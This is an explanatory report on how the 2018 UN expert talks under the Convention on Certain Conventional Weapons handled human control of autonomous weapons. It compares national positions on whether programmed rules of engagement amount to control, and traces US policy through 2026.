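# Human control of autonomous weapons at the 2018 UN expert talks, and whether programmed rules of engagement are enough

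## The question before the 2018 expert group

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a soldier has launched it or switched it on. It acts on what its sensors detect and on a stored description of its targets. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. An autonomous weapon need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. A drone whose remote pilot makes all the targeting decisions is not autonomous.

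In April and August 2018, government delegations met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly all of them held that people must stay in control of the use of force, or at least responsible for it. Some thought people could meet this requirement by programming a weapon's limits in advance, while others also wanted a person to make some decision during its use.

### The convention and its consensus rule

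The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, gives the protocol on blinding lasers as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. Any party may propose another protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it and binds only the states that join. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, counted 125 parties to the convention at the end of 2018.

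The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 meeting recommended a formal group that would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", a task that included discussion but not treaty negotiation. Two participants reported in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that a Russian representative had warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the group did more than hold discussions. In December 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts, and in the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) they tied its work to the agreed recommendations. They named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The group first met in November 2017, and the parties then gave it ten more days of meetings, held on 9–13 April and 27–31 August 2018.

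Despite its name, the expert group was open to every interested state, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered non-governmental organisations, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, noted. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2018), counted 84 countries at the April session. The agenda had four items: how to characterise the weapons, the human element in the use of lethal force, possible military applications, and options for dealing with the risks.

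The group's mandate, reproduced in the UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), required it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because a state can let a text pass while recording its reservations about parts of it, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. It is still much harder to reach than a majority. The UN General Assembly can outvote a dissenter, whereas in the CCW a single objecting state can block a mandate or a decision. An article for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, argues that this feature clearly mattered to states when they sent the subject to the CCW.

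The rule's advantage is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, including those that see no need for new law. But it also gives each state what critics call a de facto veto. Writing about another Geneva disarmament body with the same rule, Ebo and Prizeman add that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so opposition looks more isolated than it is. States can also use the veto on procedure. According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia refused in November 2024 to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, and the CCW's annual meeting had to proceed informally. Two years later, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules but got two more years of talks that might or might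 not lead to them.

Consensus also affects how much weight to give the 2018 documents. The whole group adopted the body of the UN report. Most of the detail on human control is in the annex, in Gill's long summary of the discussion, which was "prepared under the Chairperson's responsibility". Its sentences typically begin with "some delegations" or "it was also noted" and name no state. They are good evidence that somebody held a view but no evidence that the group shared it.

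### The law and a military's own orders

Every delegation accepted that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. Precautions in attack require those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

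None of the three rules mentions human control. In April Gill recorded the point that terms such as "human control" created no obligation under this law, although states could derive them from the duty to comply with it (UN, *Chair's summary of the discussion*, 2018). In the final report he softened this to say that the law did not "expressly" provide for such terms. Under either version, a state could argue that it only has to comply with the three rules.

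Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force, and they are distinct from law. A government or commander issues them for a particular operation and can change them overnight. They may be stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding all fire near a border during peace talks, but they cannot permit what the law prohibits. Obeying them therefore does not make a strike lawful. Soldiers can follow every order and still carry out a disproportionate attack if the orders were badly written or the situation has changed since they were issued.

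The group did not define rules of engagement in 2018. They appear in its report only in the evidence of Anthony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, who suggested that they would probably provide the criteria for the separate tasks a machine performs.

### The chair's diagram and his list of terms

To give the delegations something common to argue over, Gill showed them a diagram, the "sunrise slide", of the points at which people touch a weapon in the course of its life. The April version had four stages, from research to use. Some delegations wanted a stage before the first and another after the last, and the August version had both:

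| Stage | What people do there |
|---|---|
| 0. Political direction | Set national policy on weapons development and decide what to procure |
| 1. Research and development | Write the algorithms, train the software, and build in the means for an operator to intervene |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Check that forces can use the weapon within the law |
| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Train the users, then frame and adjust the weapon's mission |
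| 4. Use and abort | Activate the weapon, monitor it, and override it if necessary |
| 5. Assessment after use | Establish what happened and who is accountable |

A solid line on the slide stood for regulation. National rules could cover every stage, while international or industry rules might have a more limited reach.

The diagram fairly describes how weapons come about, but it did not settle the dispute because it does not show which of the six stages a state may skip. A government that relies on programming can point to plenty of human activity in the first three. Some delegations argued that no single touchpoint could capture the human role, and that spreading control over many stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. Others insisted on human control in the later stages. They wanted people to make the concrete decisions on the "when and where"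 of force, and they wanted an operator who could understand the situation and override the machine, at least while it was selecting and engaging a target.

In the April summary, "delegations" noted that people already exert human control in the research and development phase, but the final report changed this to "some delegations". Gill gave no reason for the edit, but it would make sense if the claim had met with resistance.

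Gill also listed the terms that delegations had been using, in a grid from which a reader could assemble a phrase by taking one entry from each column. The first column held four verbs, including "preserving" and "ensuring". The next held six qualifiers. "Minimum level of" and "minimum indispensable extent of" were the most modest, while "sufficient", "appropriate", "substantive" and "meaningful" were more demanding. The word "human" was fixed, and eight nouns could follow it. Participation and involvement require little more than a person's presence, while supervision and validation require the person to watch or check something. Control, decision and judgment go further, and responsibility could apply to someone nowhere near the weapon.

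The grid yields 192 phrases, which can differ widely in meaning. "Preserving a minimum level of human supervision" might mean that somebody watches a screen. "Ensuring meaningful human control" seems to require much more, although its supporters had not agreed on what it included. According to Just Security, most states in 2016 favoured "meaningful human control" without defining it, while the United States kept to "appropriate human judgment", a phrase from a Defense Department directive. The delegations of 2018 could all reaffirm the importance of "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement" because the "or" did not commit them to any one of these terms.

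### Two readings of control

Soon after the August session, the legal scholar Rain Liivoja described the disagreement in *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots* (2018). On a broad reading, human control includes a weapon's design, testing, acquisition and deployment, so a human who programs a weapon does in fact control it. On a narrow reading, a person has to act at the critical time, and programming is a poor substitute for that.

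Liivoja tested the narrow reading on weapons that armed forces already own. If control means a conscious human decision about each target in real time, the reading casts doubt on Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched it on. Navies have had guns of this type since the 1970s without much controversy. If control means being able to abort until the moment of impact, spears and bullets fail the test as well. A sensible narrow standard would accept the spear, because the thrower picked the target a second earlier. Phalanx is the harder case, since nobody picks the individual missile.

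The broad reading excludes very little. People program every autonomous weapon, so if programming is control, every such weapon is under human control from the start. The exception might be a machine that learns in the field and redefines its own targets, a possibility the delegations discussed. Even the demand that people decide the "when and where" of force leaves much unsettled, because an officer who draws a boundary on a map and sets a time limit has, in a sense, decided both. The two sides disagree more about how large the area may be and how far in advance the decision may be made than about whether humans matter.

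### Four standards, from the weakest to the strictest

Several positions lie between the two readings. This report arranges them as four standards, from weakest to strongest, but the group adopted no such scale. The report also uses "programmed rules of engagement" as shorthand for the first standard, and the phrase is not any state's official wording.

Suppose a drone can circle over a valley for two hours, looking for truck-mounted air-defence radars, and dives on the first one it finds. Families fleeing the fighting have pitched tents beside one of the trucks. The radar is still a military objective, so the drone would have identified its target correctly, but the likely deaths in the tents may make the attack disproportionate.

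The standard of programmed control requires only that people write target descriptions, boundaries and engagement rules into the weapon before launch. The drone meets this standard because engineers have stored the radar's signal, and officers have marked the edges of the valley and added a rule against striking within 300 metres of any hospital on a list. The tents went up after the officers drew up the list, so the rule does not cover them and the drone attacks. Better programming might have included a way to recognise tents, but only if somebody had anticipated them.

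The second standard, appropriate human judgement, is the American one. It lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation. Over empty desert, the written limits might supply all the judgement needed. In a valley with people in it, the commander might have to study recent pictures first or keep an operator watching. What happens to those people depends on what the attacking side considers appropriate that day. The standard ranks above programmed control because it can demand more, although in easy cases the two may require the same thing.

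Control per attack requires a commander who knows the situation and sets the target type, area and duration for each attack. That morning's reconnaissance shows the tents at the northern end of the valley, so the commander confines the drone to the southern end and limits the attack to forty minutes. The drone still chooses which truck to strike, and nobody sees its choice beforehand. If more families stop beside a truck in the south ten minutes after launch, the commander's decision rests on outdated information.

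The strictest standard, control per target, requires that a person choose or approve each target, or be able to stop the weapon before it strikes. The drone sends back a picture, and the operator sees the tents and refuses the strike. This works as long as the picture is clear, the radio link holds and the operator has time to look properly. If an enemy jams the link, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, but one that a person can only call off continues its attack unless its designers have made it break off when it loses contact.

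## The American and Russian papers: programming as human control

Russia and the United States both told the group that people can direct the use of force through a weapon's programming, without choosing or approving each target. Russia submitted its paper on 4 April 2018, just before the first session, and the United States submitted its own on 28 August, during the second. The American paper is numbered WP.4, but the group's report lists it as WP.11.

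### Machines that carry out the commander's intent

Many delegations were asking how much a person has to do. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) started instead from whether the machine does what its commander and operator intend. If it does, the American delegation reasoned, a commander and operator who intend to obey the law and spare civilians can act on that intention. The delegation took its safeguards from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The safeguards are meant to reduce "unintended engagements" and to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

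The directive defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The term also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Accidental attacks on civilians or friendly troops therefore count, but so does the drone's strike on the radar truck in the valley if the deaths in the tents are disproportionate. Passing the American test thus requires more than the machine following its program.

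The United States added that even an attack on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts change significantly between the authorisation and the strike, for example because the parties have negotiated a ceasefire. To address this, the directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period that matches its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

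A time limit shortens the period in which the facts can change, but the weapon cannot use it to detect a change. If the commander allows the drone two hours and a ceasefire begins after forty minutes, the drone is still inside its limit and will attack unless somebody can contact it to stop the attack. The American delegation's example is therefore a good argument for being able to call a weapon back, although the delegation did not draw that conclusion.

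The delegation declined to set a single level of human judgement, because the right level could differ between types of warfare and even between the functions of a single weapon. Less human involvement is sometimes better, as with Phalanx and similar air defences, which hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. The delegation expected such cases to become more common as the technology improved.

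This flexibility avoids pointless approvals, such as asking a sailor to confirm each missile that is seconds from the ship. It also lets the human role shrink over the years without any change to the policy's wording. Because the state that owns the weapon decides how much human involvement is appropriate, another state would find it hard to show that the owner had required too little.

### The American case against "control"

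The United States argued that judgement over the use of force differs from control over a weapon. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement, approving by reflex every strike the machine recommended. Conversely, a machine that takes over basic tasks can give an operator more time to understand the wider situation.

The delegation illustrated the second point with a safety system on American military aircraft that briefly takes control from the pilot to achieve what the pilot wants. When the computer detects that the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, it takes over, pulls away and hands control back.

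The button example shows that control is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. A supporter of control per target could accept the example and reply that the operator needs enough time and information to look properly. The aircraft example is a weaker guide to targeting. Hardly any pilot ever wants to hit the ground, so engineers can build that intention in permanently, whereas a commander's wish to strike a particular truck depends on what is next to it.

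More important for programmed control was the claim that software can carry human intent. The delegation stated that the directive's wording reflected a deliberate decision to permit weapons that people have programmed to make targeting "decisions". It gave two examples of how this could work with fairly simple machines:

- Programmers could confine a weapon to a geographic area. If the whole area is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, sending the weapon there resembles firing artillery at it.
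- Engineers could give a weapon sensors for a "signature", a characteristic specific to a military objective. Enemy radars, for instance, emit signals on frequencies that rarely occur in nature or among civilian objects, and many states already have weapons that home in on them.

In both cases people make the legal assessment beforehand, and the machine only has to recognise a boundary or a signal. The United States therefore does not have to argue that software can understand the law of armed conflict. It said explicitly that nobody needs to program a machine to decide whether something is a military objective.

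Both examples, however, address distinction but not proportionality. A radar's signal identifies the truck but gives no information about the tents. An area that is a lawful target may have civilians working in it or living just outside. The delegation accepted that the commander must make the legal judgements on distinction and proportionality when using such a weapon. To make them, the commander needs some knowledge of the place where the weapon will strike, which the programming alone cannot provide.

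The delegation also denied that autonomy reduces human control over force. It argued that sensors and computers let people set when, where and how a weapon will strike without steering it throughout, and that a missile that finds a programmed type of target carries out their intentions better than one with no such guidance. Letting a missile "select" a target, in its view, therefore takes no decision away from anyone. It is fair to compare the missile with a weapon that has no programming or sensors, but a supporter of stricter control would compare it with an equally accurate missile that a person can still call off.

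The United States' remaining objections were to an international standard. It argued that control systems differ so much from weapon to weapon that lessons about one may not help with another. The CCW's protocols protect civilians through distinction, proportionality and precautions, and none of them is meant to increase human control as such. The United States saw control as a useful means to those ends that should not become an end in itself. It also expected technology to overtake any new standard soon after states agreed on it, and recommended that states exchange experience and review their weapons against the law's basic principles.

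The argument that changing technology will make requirements obsolete is convincing against a technical specification, such as a minimum quality of video link. It is less convincing against a general requirement that the commander know the situation in the target area, which would still make sense even if new technology changed how commanders met it.

### Russia: algorithms set by people, methods chosen by states

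*Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) was mainly about what should count as an autonomous weapon. Russia opposed a definition based only on the critical functions, which its translators called "aim identification and hit command". Such a definition would include highly automated weapons that armed forces already had. Russia considered these weapons effective and selective enough to comply with the law, and thought that better autonomy could reduce accidental strikes on civilians. It wanted the group to consider only future weapons with "advanced" artificial intelligence and to exclude existing drones.

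Russia then argued that defining the weapons by the two critical functions would suggest that states wanted to take these functions back from machines and reserve them for people. It said that those who proposed this "forget" that people set the machine's functions in the first place, through algorithms. In the next sentence, Russia affirmed that human control over the machine was necessary. Together, the two sentences suggest that writing the algorithms is at least part of that control. Russia gave no examples of how programmers would capture a commander's intentions, so its claim is much less developed than the American one.

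Some delegations wanted universal criteria for a "significant" level of human control. Russia doubted that such criteria could be developed or would have practical results, and said that states should rely on their own standards. It said the group's ultimate aim could include keeping a "due level" of human control, but that the "specific forms and methods of such control should remain at the discretion of States".

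Control is hard to measure, but the law of armed conflict already contains standards that can't be measured precisely. Commanders must apply the rule of proportionality, for example, even though no one has a formula for weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage. The greater difficulty with Russia's position is that it accepts a due level of control but lets each state decide what that level involves, so other governments would have no way of telling whether Russia had kept to it.

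Although both governments argued against an international standard, they disagreed on several points. Russia kept the word "control" but rejected attempts to measure control, whereas the United States considered the word misleading. The Americans used existing weapons as their main evidence that autonomy can be safe and lawful, while Russia wanted to exclude those weapons from the discussion. The American directive defines autonomous weapons by the functions that Russia considered an inadequate basis for a definition.

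Russia's defence ministry used a different definition, which covers unmanned equipment "that is not a munition", whether it works autonomously or by remote control. A drone that destroys itself by diving on a radar is arguably a munition, so it might fall outside this definition.

The two papers also commit their governments to different degrees. The United States described a published policy with tests, training and official approvals, and anyone can compare its conduct with that policy. Russia described no comparable procedure. It did go beyond programming in saying that commanders setting a combat mission should assess the likely threat to civilians and take all possible steps to prevent losses, but it did not say how recent or detailed the assessment must be.

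### Who is responsible for the strike

Both governments held that humans remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do. According to the United States, people are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose, and the absence of manual control creates no gap in accountability. A machine is not an "intervening moral agent", someone whose own choice comes between the commander's order and the result, so the operators and their superiors remain accountable for using it.

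The Russian Federation placed responsibility for the decision to use a weapon on "the relevant officer". In the next paragraph it named the human who "operates or programs the robot system and orders to use" it. This wording includes the programmer, whom the Americans did not mention. It is unclear whether Russia meant one person or several.

The argument rebuts the suggestion that a commander could blame the machine, but it is weaker support for the claim that somebody will deserve blame when an attack goes wrong. Suppose the drone kills refugees in their tents in the valley, even though the engineers tested it properly, the officers marked every hospital they knew of, and the commander had no reason to expect refugees there. Each of them made a defensible decision and can answer for it, but perhaps none of them did anything wrong.

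Accountability does not prevent the strike either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately accepted responsibility, which was easy to assign because one person had judged that particular situation, but knowing who was responsible did not help the wounded. A state can preserve responsibility while giving up much of its control.

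### An earlier decision, written into software

A more systematic defence of programming as control appeared on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which does not adopt the posts there as its own position. *Autonomous control is human control* came out of a meeting of academic, military and government experts in Melbourne in March 2018. It argues that an autonomous weapon is physically a weapon connected to a computer, which runs software written by people. The software determines whether and when the weapon attacks, and how it responds to changes around it. On this argument, people control the weapon through the computer, even if nobody can watch or intervene.

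On this view, a machine cannot decide anything in the relevant sense, so the common contrast between human and machine decisions is mistaken. The choice is instead between a decision that a person makes during the attack and a decision process that people specified earlier and a machine carries out.

The post concedes that operators of some autonomous weapons might still make much the same decisions as before, down to choosing individual targets. With other weapons, they would make only broader, "more policy-like decisions" and leave the individual targets to the software.

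A person who sets a policy decides about a kind of case without seeing the particular cases that follow. An officer who orders a drone to attack any air-defence radar in a valley, for example, has decided about the radars there in general. Such a decision may be enough for a warship far from civilian traffic. But proportionality requires a judgement about the harm expected from a given attack, and a policy can replace that judgement only where the relevant facts are predictable. This limit does not refute the argument that programming is a form of control, but it shows how weak that control can become.

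According to the ICRC post, not every program is adequate control, and forces may use autonomous functions only as far as they can show that the weapon will meet every legal and ethical requirement. Some operations may need a great deal of direct human involvement. On this account, "meaningful human control" means whatever human or technical measures ensure that the weapon meets those requirements. Those who object to autonomous killing because it offends human dignity, or because it makes war politically easier, could ask for a minimum human role as a separate requirement, but they should not present it as a question of control.

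One reader asked how programmers could control a weapon that goes on learning after they have finished. The argument's defender replied below the post that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn and verify the restrictions in advance. The defender acknowledged that it was still an open question whether a state would need a new legal review each time the weapon learned something significant. Another reader doubted that a programmer's choice of software design amounts to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective. That objection also applies to weapons that do not learn, because the programmer has usually never seen the object.

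### If the weapon does not "function as anticipated"

The ICRC post makes an exception for malfunctions, and critics of the American paper also focused on malfunctions. Acheson (2018) wrote *Effectuating our intention* for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reported daily on the talks. Acheson objected that the American position assumes weapons will do what the commander wants even when nobody controls their targeting, because engineering, tests and training will make them "function as anticipated". Acheson pointed to many scientists and technology workers who had warned against treating software as infallible, and quoted a programmer's remark about self-driving cars that nobody can fully understand the code in which new software has to operate.

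The United States accepted that its weapons could fail. The directive requires them to "function as anticipated", and also calls for tests under realistic conditions and analysis of unexpected behaviour. The United States cited cases in which Patriot missile crews had shot down friendly aircraft, and concluded that better training could prevent such mistakes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it by never attacking.

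Acheson's objection is nevertheless hard to answer. Tests can only cover conditions that the testers think of or happen to come across. More reliable software also would not stop a weapon that functions exactly as its makers anticipated from doing something its commander did not want, as happens when the drone finds the right truck next to families' tents that nobody knew about.

The Pentagon's directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI. But in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts.

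The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles. The sample is small and includes tools that are not weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. But the American case depends more on testing and monitoring than on a person being present at the time of the attack, so gaps in that work seriously weaken it.

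The position probably holds better in some surroundings than in others. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse a sensor. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a person at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. The American term "appropriate" could allow for that distinction but does not require it.

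### What the American directive demands beyond programming

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 permits a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. The department counts a weapon as autonomous whether or not an operator can override it. It does not require a person to approve each target, so in that respect programmed control could be enough.

The drone over the valley would still need two rounds of approval. Under the directive, it is fully autonomous because it looks for a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, rather than a specific group that an operator has selected. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary would have to approve it again before fielding.

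The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from this senior review, including weapons that attack only what an operator has selected and supervised defences that protect bases, ships and vehicles from incoming objects. None of the exemptions covers the drone, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The people who wrote the drone's limits would have met some of the substantive demands. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that match its users' intentions, or else to stop or ask for instructions, and programmers can write that into the software. Other demands need work that the programmed rules cannot supply:

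- Testers must show that the drone works in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts to it. After fielding, the service must monitor changes in its use and surroundings that could cause it to fail.
- The armed services must train the operators and certify that they can exercise appropriate judgement. The controls have to be easy for them to understand, show the weapon's status, and include clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
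- Lawyers must review the weapon, and the senior officials must confirm that its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets.
- Those who authorise or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law and the rules of engagement.

The last requirement matters most to the dispute over programming. People must follow the rules of engagement even when engineers have written a version of them into the machine. A commander who launched the drone without recent information about a populated valley would probably not be acting with appropriate care.

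For weapons that use artificial intelligence, the Pentagon's ethical principles also require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If that means stopping a drone in flight, programmed control would not meet the requirement. But the principle does not mention individual weapons in flight, and an official could read it as the ability to withdraw a faulty model from service.

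The directive therefore requires more than programmed control, but most of its additional requirements apply before launch. If the commander considered it appropriate, a weapon that had passed its tests and reviews could attack a target that no one had examined, with no one able to stop it.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, dates the directive's last update to January 2023. The update mostly clarified the directive, lengthening it from 15 pages to 24 and adding a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. But one change matters for programmed boundaries, because it added limits on geographic area and other operating conditions to the time limit that the American delegation quoted in 2018.

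On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue a new version of the 2023 text and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains in place.

The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". A written boundary alone would not meet this definition. The definition does not specify how quickly anyone must be able to act, so it might mean an operator stopping an attack or an engineer correcting the software a week later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the president placed accountability for the use of AI with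 the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This is close to the American view in 2018 that commanders answer for their machines.

Analysts disagree about how much the new version should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the directive and tightening its definitions, because people routinely confuse its categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, favours a broader definition that would treat the software linking sensors, target selection and weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

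The Pentagon has revised its instructions on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the version approved in April 2026 describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The instructions also say that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas.

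Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". In 2018 the United States had defended weapons that autonomously select and strike targets within programmed limits. The two statements are compatible only if the official meant to exclude older automatic weapons such as Phalanx, or did not count their software as AI.

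The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, used the established formula in November 2026: "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). The word "appropriate" leaves how much judgment is required as open as it was in 2018, though the statement sounds strict.

Some American lawyers would drop the distinction between judgement and control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in a disjointed form, through measures at different stages of a weapon's life, and should adopt it openly for targeting. If that is right, the Americans in Geneva objected partly to the term, and the substantive disagreement would be about which of those measures a commander may do without.

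Members of Congress have tried to settle some of this by law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill approved by a Senate panel in 2026 would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected their targets and include a fail-safe that permits manual control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticizes the proposed legislation for not explaining what human judgement would look like. The required features would let an operator step in, but they don't specify what the operator must consider. Even so, the bill would rule out a drone that nobody could supervise or stop after launch, however carefully its programmers had drawn its boundaries.

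## The British, French and Australian papers: control across a weapon's life

Britain agreed with the United States that existing law was sufficient, but did not share its discomfort with the word "control". Britain's August paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, described control as something people exercise throughout a weapon's life, from the policy that calls for the weapon to the assessment of what it did. France's paper that month was about human-machine interaction, and Australia's was about its weapons reviews, the legal checks a state makes before fielding a new weapon.

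On this view, programming and an operator's ability to abort are two of many contributions to control. A government can admit that nobody supervises a certain weapon in flight and still say that people control it, because officials, engineers, testers, lawyers and commanders have all shaped what it does. This standard requires more than programmed control, but it is unclear whether any of the contributions is indispensable.

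*It Takes a Village* (Jayanti and Avin, 2024) quotes and summarises the British paper. Britain wanted the group to agree on which elements of control humans should keep, and to stop arguing over definitions that might never win consensus. Its approach was "human-centric, through-life" and did not depend on any particular technology. Britain said it already tested new weapons for legal compliance at several stages of development.

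### Who decides what

Jayanti and Avin tested the British position with a mock parliamentary inquiry into a scenario in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They interviewed 18 experts in fields such as procurement, military law and robotics, for between 45 minutes and two hours each, and asked who should answer for the death and what an inquiry would need to know. From the interviews they drew up a list of the points at which people make decisions, which the table condenses. The list is not the government's, but it gives specific examples of the human control that the British position describes.

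| Stage | Decisions | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Whether forces need the weapon, and which technology to pursue | Ministry of Defence, its procurement agency, contractors |
| Technical design | Whether to build for general use or for a narrow task with firmer guarantees; which failures to document | Contractors, government scientists |
| Operator's display | What data to show or leave out, and what to log for investigators | Contractors, government scientists, operators |
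| Testing | Which conditions, enemy tactics and surprises to simulate | Contractors, procurement agency, operators |
| Procurement | Whether the weapon passes legal review, how much risk to accept, how much training to buy | Procurement agency, review experts, contractors |
| Deployment | What to tell commanders about the weapon's limits, and whether the troops are ready | Commanding officers, operators |
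| Engagement | How to stay aware of the surroundings and hand over between operators | Operators |
| Feedback | Which faults to report and what to change | Operators, commanders, procurement agency, contractors |

The UN report records what delegations expected at some of these points. They said operators should know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that it suits the place where they will use it, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions. They also said that after use, investigators might need a record of the weapon's actions that they can audit or explain.

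In the example of the drone over the valley, decisions made before the morning of the attack determine most of what the commander can do to protect the families. A contractor decides whether the drone will carry a camera as well as a radar sensor, testers decide whether to pitch tents beside one of the trucks on the range, and procurement officials decide whether to pay for a radio link that survives jamming. An operator can call off a strike only if somebody designed, bought and tested the means to do so. A rule that covers only the last minute before impact would miss these earlier decisions.

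### What France requires of command

France gives more attention to the chain of command. France (2021), drawing on its earlier papers, said that humans must always define and validate a weapon's rules of use, its rules of engagement and a precise framework for its mission. It said humans must also "make critical decisions over the use of force", within a chain of responsibility, command and internal control.

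Officers could do everything in the first of those sentences before launch, so on its own it comes close to programmed control. The requirement about critical decisions seems to add something, but France did not say which decisions are critical, and a commander's decision to send the drone into the valley is arguably one of them.

The UN report describes a stricter version, which it attributes only to "delegations". Under it, humans must frame a weapon's mission and make any later changes to it, a principle the report calls subordination. The report also includes a comment that the chain of command must keep at least an intermittent communication link with the weapon. That would exclude a drone that nobody can reach after launch, but would still allow a drone to strike between two contacts.

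France takes a narrow view of which weapons are beyond human control. According to War on the Rocks, its defence ethics committee defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can both change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by human command. A drone with fixed rules therefore falls outside the definition, even if its commander knew nothing about the area where it was used.

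### How a weapons review works

Australia's paper described how the country reviews weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds only parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but its own directive requires legal reviews.

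In Britain, serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out weapon reviews, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes lawyers who stay in contact with procurement teams and see the results of tests, trials and modelling. Much of this material is classified, and the ministry acknowledged that states had published little about how they review weapons.

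Before a weapon is fielded, such a review can establish whether a treaty bans it, whether its users can direct it at a military objective, and how it performed under trial conditions. The lawyers can also recommend limits on its use, such as allowing the drone in open desert but not in inhabited valleys, or requiring same-day reconnaissance. They cannot judge whether a particular strike will be proportionate. The review therefore approves a weapon for certain uses, and someone else has to decide whether a given attack is one of them.

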